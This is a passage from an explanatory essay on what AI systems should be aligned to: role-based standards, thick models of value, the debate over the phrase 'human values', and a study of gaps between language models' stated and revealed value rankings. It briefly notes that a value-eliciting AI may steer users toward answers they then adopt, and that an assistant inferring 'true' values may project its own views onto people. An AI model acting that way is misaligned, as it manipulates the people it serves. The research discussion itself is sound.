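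A better program could account for the order of her purchases, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have deeper objections. One is Armstrong and Mindermann's point that we can't distinguish people's mistakes from their values from behavior alone. Another is that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may have no settled way of trading one value against another, which a single number for each option can't represent.

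Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers design each system to meet standards suited to its social role, rather than to match users' preferences, and that everyone with a stake in those standards help negotiate them. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should do what a good assistant would do.

We already judge people this way. A waiter who has heard Maya condemn factory farming should still bring her the chicken she orders, but a dietitian she is paying to help her give up meat should ask her about the order. Both can act well without deciding which of her values is the real one.

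This seems to me the most practical of the proposals, but it doesn't settle whether a shopping agent should act like the waiter or the dietitian. Maya could choose, but many people never change a default setting, as the retirement plans showed, so the developer's choice would often stand. The proposal also leaves out the chickens, who have the most at stake but can't negotiate.

### Thicker models of value

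Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want to keep values as the target but use a richer concept of them. They argue that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. A person who puts work ahead of family looks the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of what others will think. A company that counts how often people open its app can mistake compulsive scrolling for a wish to connect with friends.

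Written principles have a different weakness, which is that their wording can be ambiguous. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help her pass, and refusing might help her learn, but the word "helpful" doesn't specify which kind of help matters.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value," which record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things that matter. These models also restrict what counts as a value, so a passing fad or political slogan would not qualify. Edelman and colleagues compare this restriction to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say.

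Their main example is a study by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, in which a language model interviewed people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible." When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they mentioned considerations like whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in a given situation, and the researchers combined these judgments into a map of how the values relate. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

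The study defines values as criteria for choosing that aren't merely a means to something else. Maya's £3 would fail this test, but her daughter's school trip might pass, which seems right. The method could easily miss other things people care about, because an interview records what they endorse when asked to reflect. If Maya talks about cages and never mentions the Sunday roast she looks forward to all week, the model will leave the roast out.

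An AI system that asks people about their values may also suggest the answers. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with such a system, it is hard to distinguish what users would have said on their own from suggestions they merely accepted. The choice-blindness experiments make this a serious worry. After experimenters secretly changed the survey statements people had rated, people defended moral views they had not expressed.

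Edelman and colleagues also point out that economists who try to clean up preferences have to bring in outside judgments, for example about what counts as full information. Thick models also require outside judgments, about what counts as a value, but their advantage is that others can inspect and dispute these judgments. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical."

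### Is it useful to leave "human values" vague?

Researchers mean so many things by "human values" that perhaps they should stop using the phrase. Nina Panickssery (2025), in the LessWrong post *Don't Use the Phrase "Human Values"*, argues that it blurs the difference between what people prefer and what is morally good. She says it also leaves unclear whether the writer means their own values, most people's, or those people would have after reflection, and lets writers assume without argument that everyone would eventually agree. She would prefer that writers specify whose preferences they mean and say so if they think satisfying those preferences is morally good.

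In a comment elsewhere, Panickssery adds that people who want to align AI with human values rarely mean to include Hitler's. They use "human values", which sounds like a description of our species, to mean the values they approve of. In the true-self experiments, people did something similar when judging an individual's true self.

A reply on the same forum, *The Ambiguity of "Human Values" Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, defends the phrase on two grounds. First, newcomers to AI alignment immediately start arguing about which values a machine should have, when the hard technical problem is how to point a mind at any target at all. The post compares them to a committee that is planning a nuclear power plant but spends its time on the color of the bike shed. A vague phrase lets everyone fill in the values they like and return to the technical problem. Second, people's values seem to be distinct from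 their preferences, goals, morals and emotions, but nobody can yet describe them properly, so "human values" serves as a placeholder.

Panickssery replied that readers won't know that the vagueness is deliberate, and suggested "alignment target" or "developer's goal" instead. The phrase's defender largely agreed with using those terms where they fit. Another reader doubted that clearer wording would help much yet, because nobody understands well enough how people's wants and values change.

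The bike-shed defense works for research on methods that would suit any target, but not for a social-media feed or a shopping agent. The data such a system learns from already give more weight either to what people do or to what they say. Developers who leave "values" vague have therefore still chosen a target, but without discussing the choice.

The defense of "human values" as a placeholder assumes that there is one thing for the phrase to refer to. That could be true if valuing is a single inner state, as on the layer account. If valuing is a cluster of dispositions that usually go together, a better understanding of the mind might give us several things the phrase could refer to and no reason to pick one.

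### Should machines learn from our aspirations?

Aspirations are attractive among the more definite targets because people don't always act as they think they should. They lie, lose their tempers, and buy things they think nobody should buy. A machine that learned its values from our conduct would treat these failings as goals, and if it served millions of people, it could make the failings worse. Parents who swear don't usually want their children to copy them. One might therefore want machines to learn from what people are trying to become, as coherent extrapolated volition does when it refers to the people we wished we were.

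This can go wrong, as it would have for Huckleberry Finn, whose conduct was better than his principles. A machine that helped him live up to those principles would have helped him turn Jim in. A machine that treated every difference between what people say and what they do as a failing would also miss whatever is good about Maya's purchases, such as a dinner her children will finish.

Someone would also have to choose whose aspirations to follow. Maya hopes to give up factory-farmed meat, while her father might hope to put a roast on the table every Sunday. If each of them has an agent, each agent can follow its owner's aspirations. But a company that trains one model for millions of people has to decide how to treat people who have expressed no aspiration. It could aim for what everyone would agree on after reflection, but that relies on people's values converging, which Panickssery accuses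 writers of assuming. In practice, a small group may decide, as the raters and researchers did for GPT-3. Of the papers in the review by Smart and colleagues that used human raters, 77% did not report how many.

Learning from behavior doesn't avoid this difficulty, because someone has to choose whose behavior to use and whether clicks, purchases or votes count. But it is easier to check. Anyone with the data can test whether a company gives people what they click on, whereas a company that claims to serve people's better selves can decide for itself what those selves want. Edelman and colleagues warn that an assistant serving the wishes people express will reinforce passing impulses, while one trying to infer their "true" values may project its own interpretation onto them.

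Simple rules set by the user could help a personal agent avoid much of this problem. Maya could tell hers to buy free-range chicken whenever it costs less than £2 extra, and change the rule whenever she liked. The agent would then follow an aspiration she had chosen, at a price she had set, without needing a theory of her true self. This doesn't help with people who never give their agent a rule.

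### Language models have a gap of their own

Even if developers agreed on a list of values, a model that endorsed the list might not act on it. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared what 24 language models endorsed with what they chose. The models named include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (released in July 2024) and Llama 4 (April 2025), Google's Gemma 3 4B (March 2025), Alibaba's Qwen3 8B (April 2025), some small Mistral models, and models from Anthropic's Claude family. All of them are older than today's leading models.

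To get the stated ranking, the researchers asked each model which of two values should take priority, using pairs drawn from 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy. To get the revealed ranking, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas, such as one about an AI system that monitors a clinical trial, and recorded which values its choices favored. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

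The match between a model's stated ranking of values and its choices in dilemmas depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Llama 3.1 405B scored about 0.2 when it had to pick one value every time. It scored about 0.7 when it could also answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. Much of the apparent gap had come from forcing the model to rank values it had no firm ranking of. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many scored near zero or below, because they declined so often that few choices were left to rank. Adding a model's stated ranking to its instructions did not reliably improve the match, and made it worse for the Claude models.

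The "revealed" preferences in this study are answers to stories, so they are closer to what people predict they would do than to what they do. A better test would be to watch models work as agents with real tools and real consequences.

The finding about forced choices may apply to people too. Whether animals or money matter more to Maya might reasonably depend on how much money is involved. If a survey makes her pick one or the other, her answer may conflict with her shopping simply because she had no general ranking to report.
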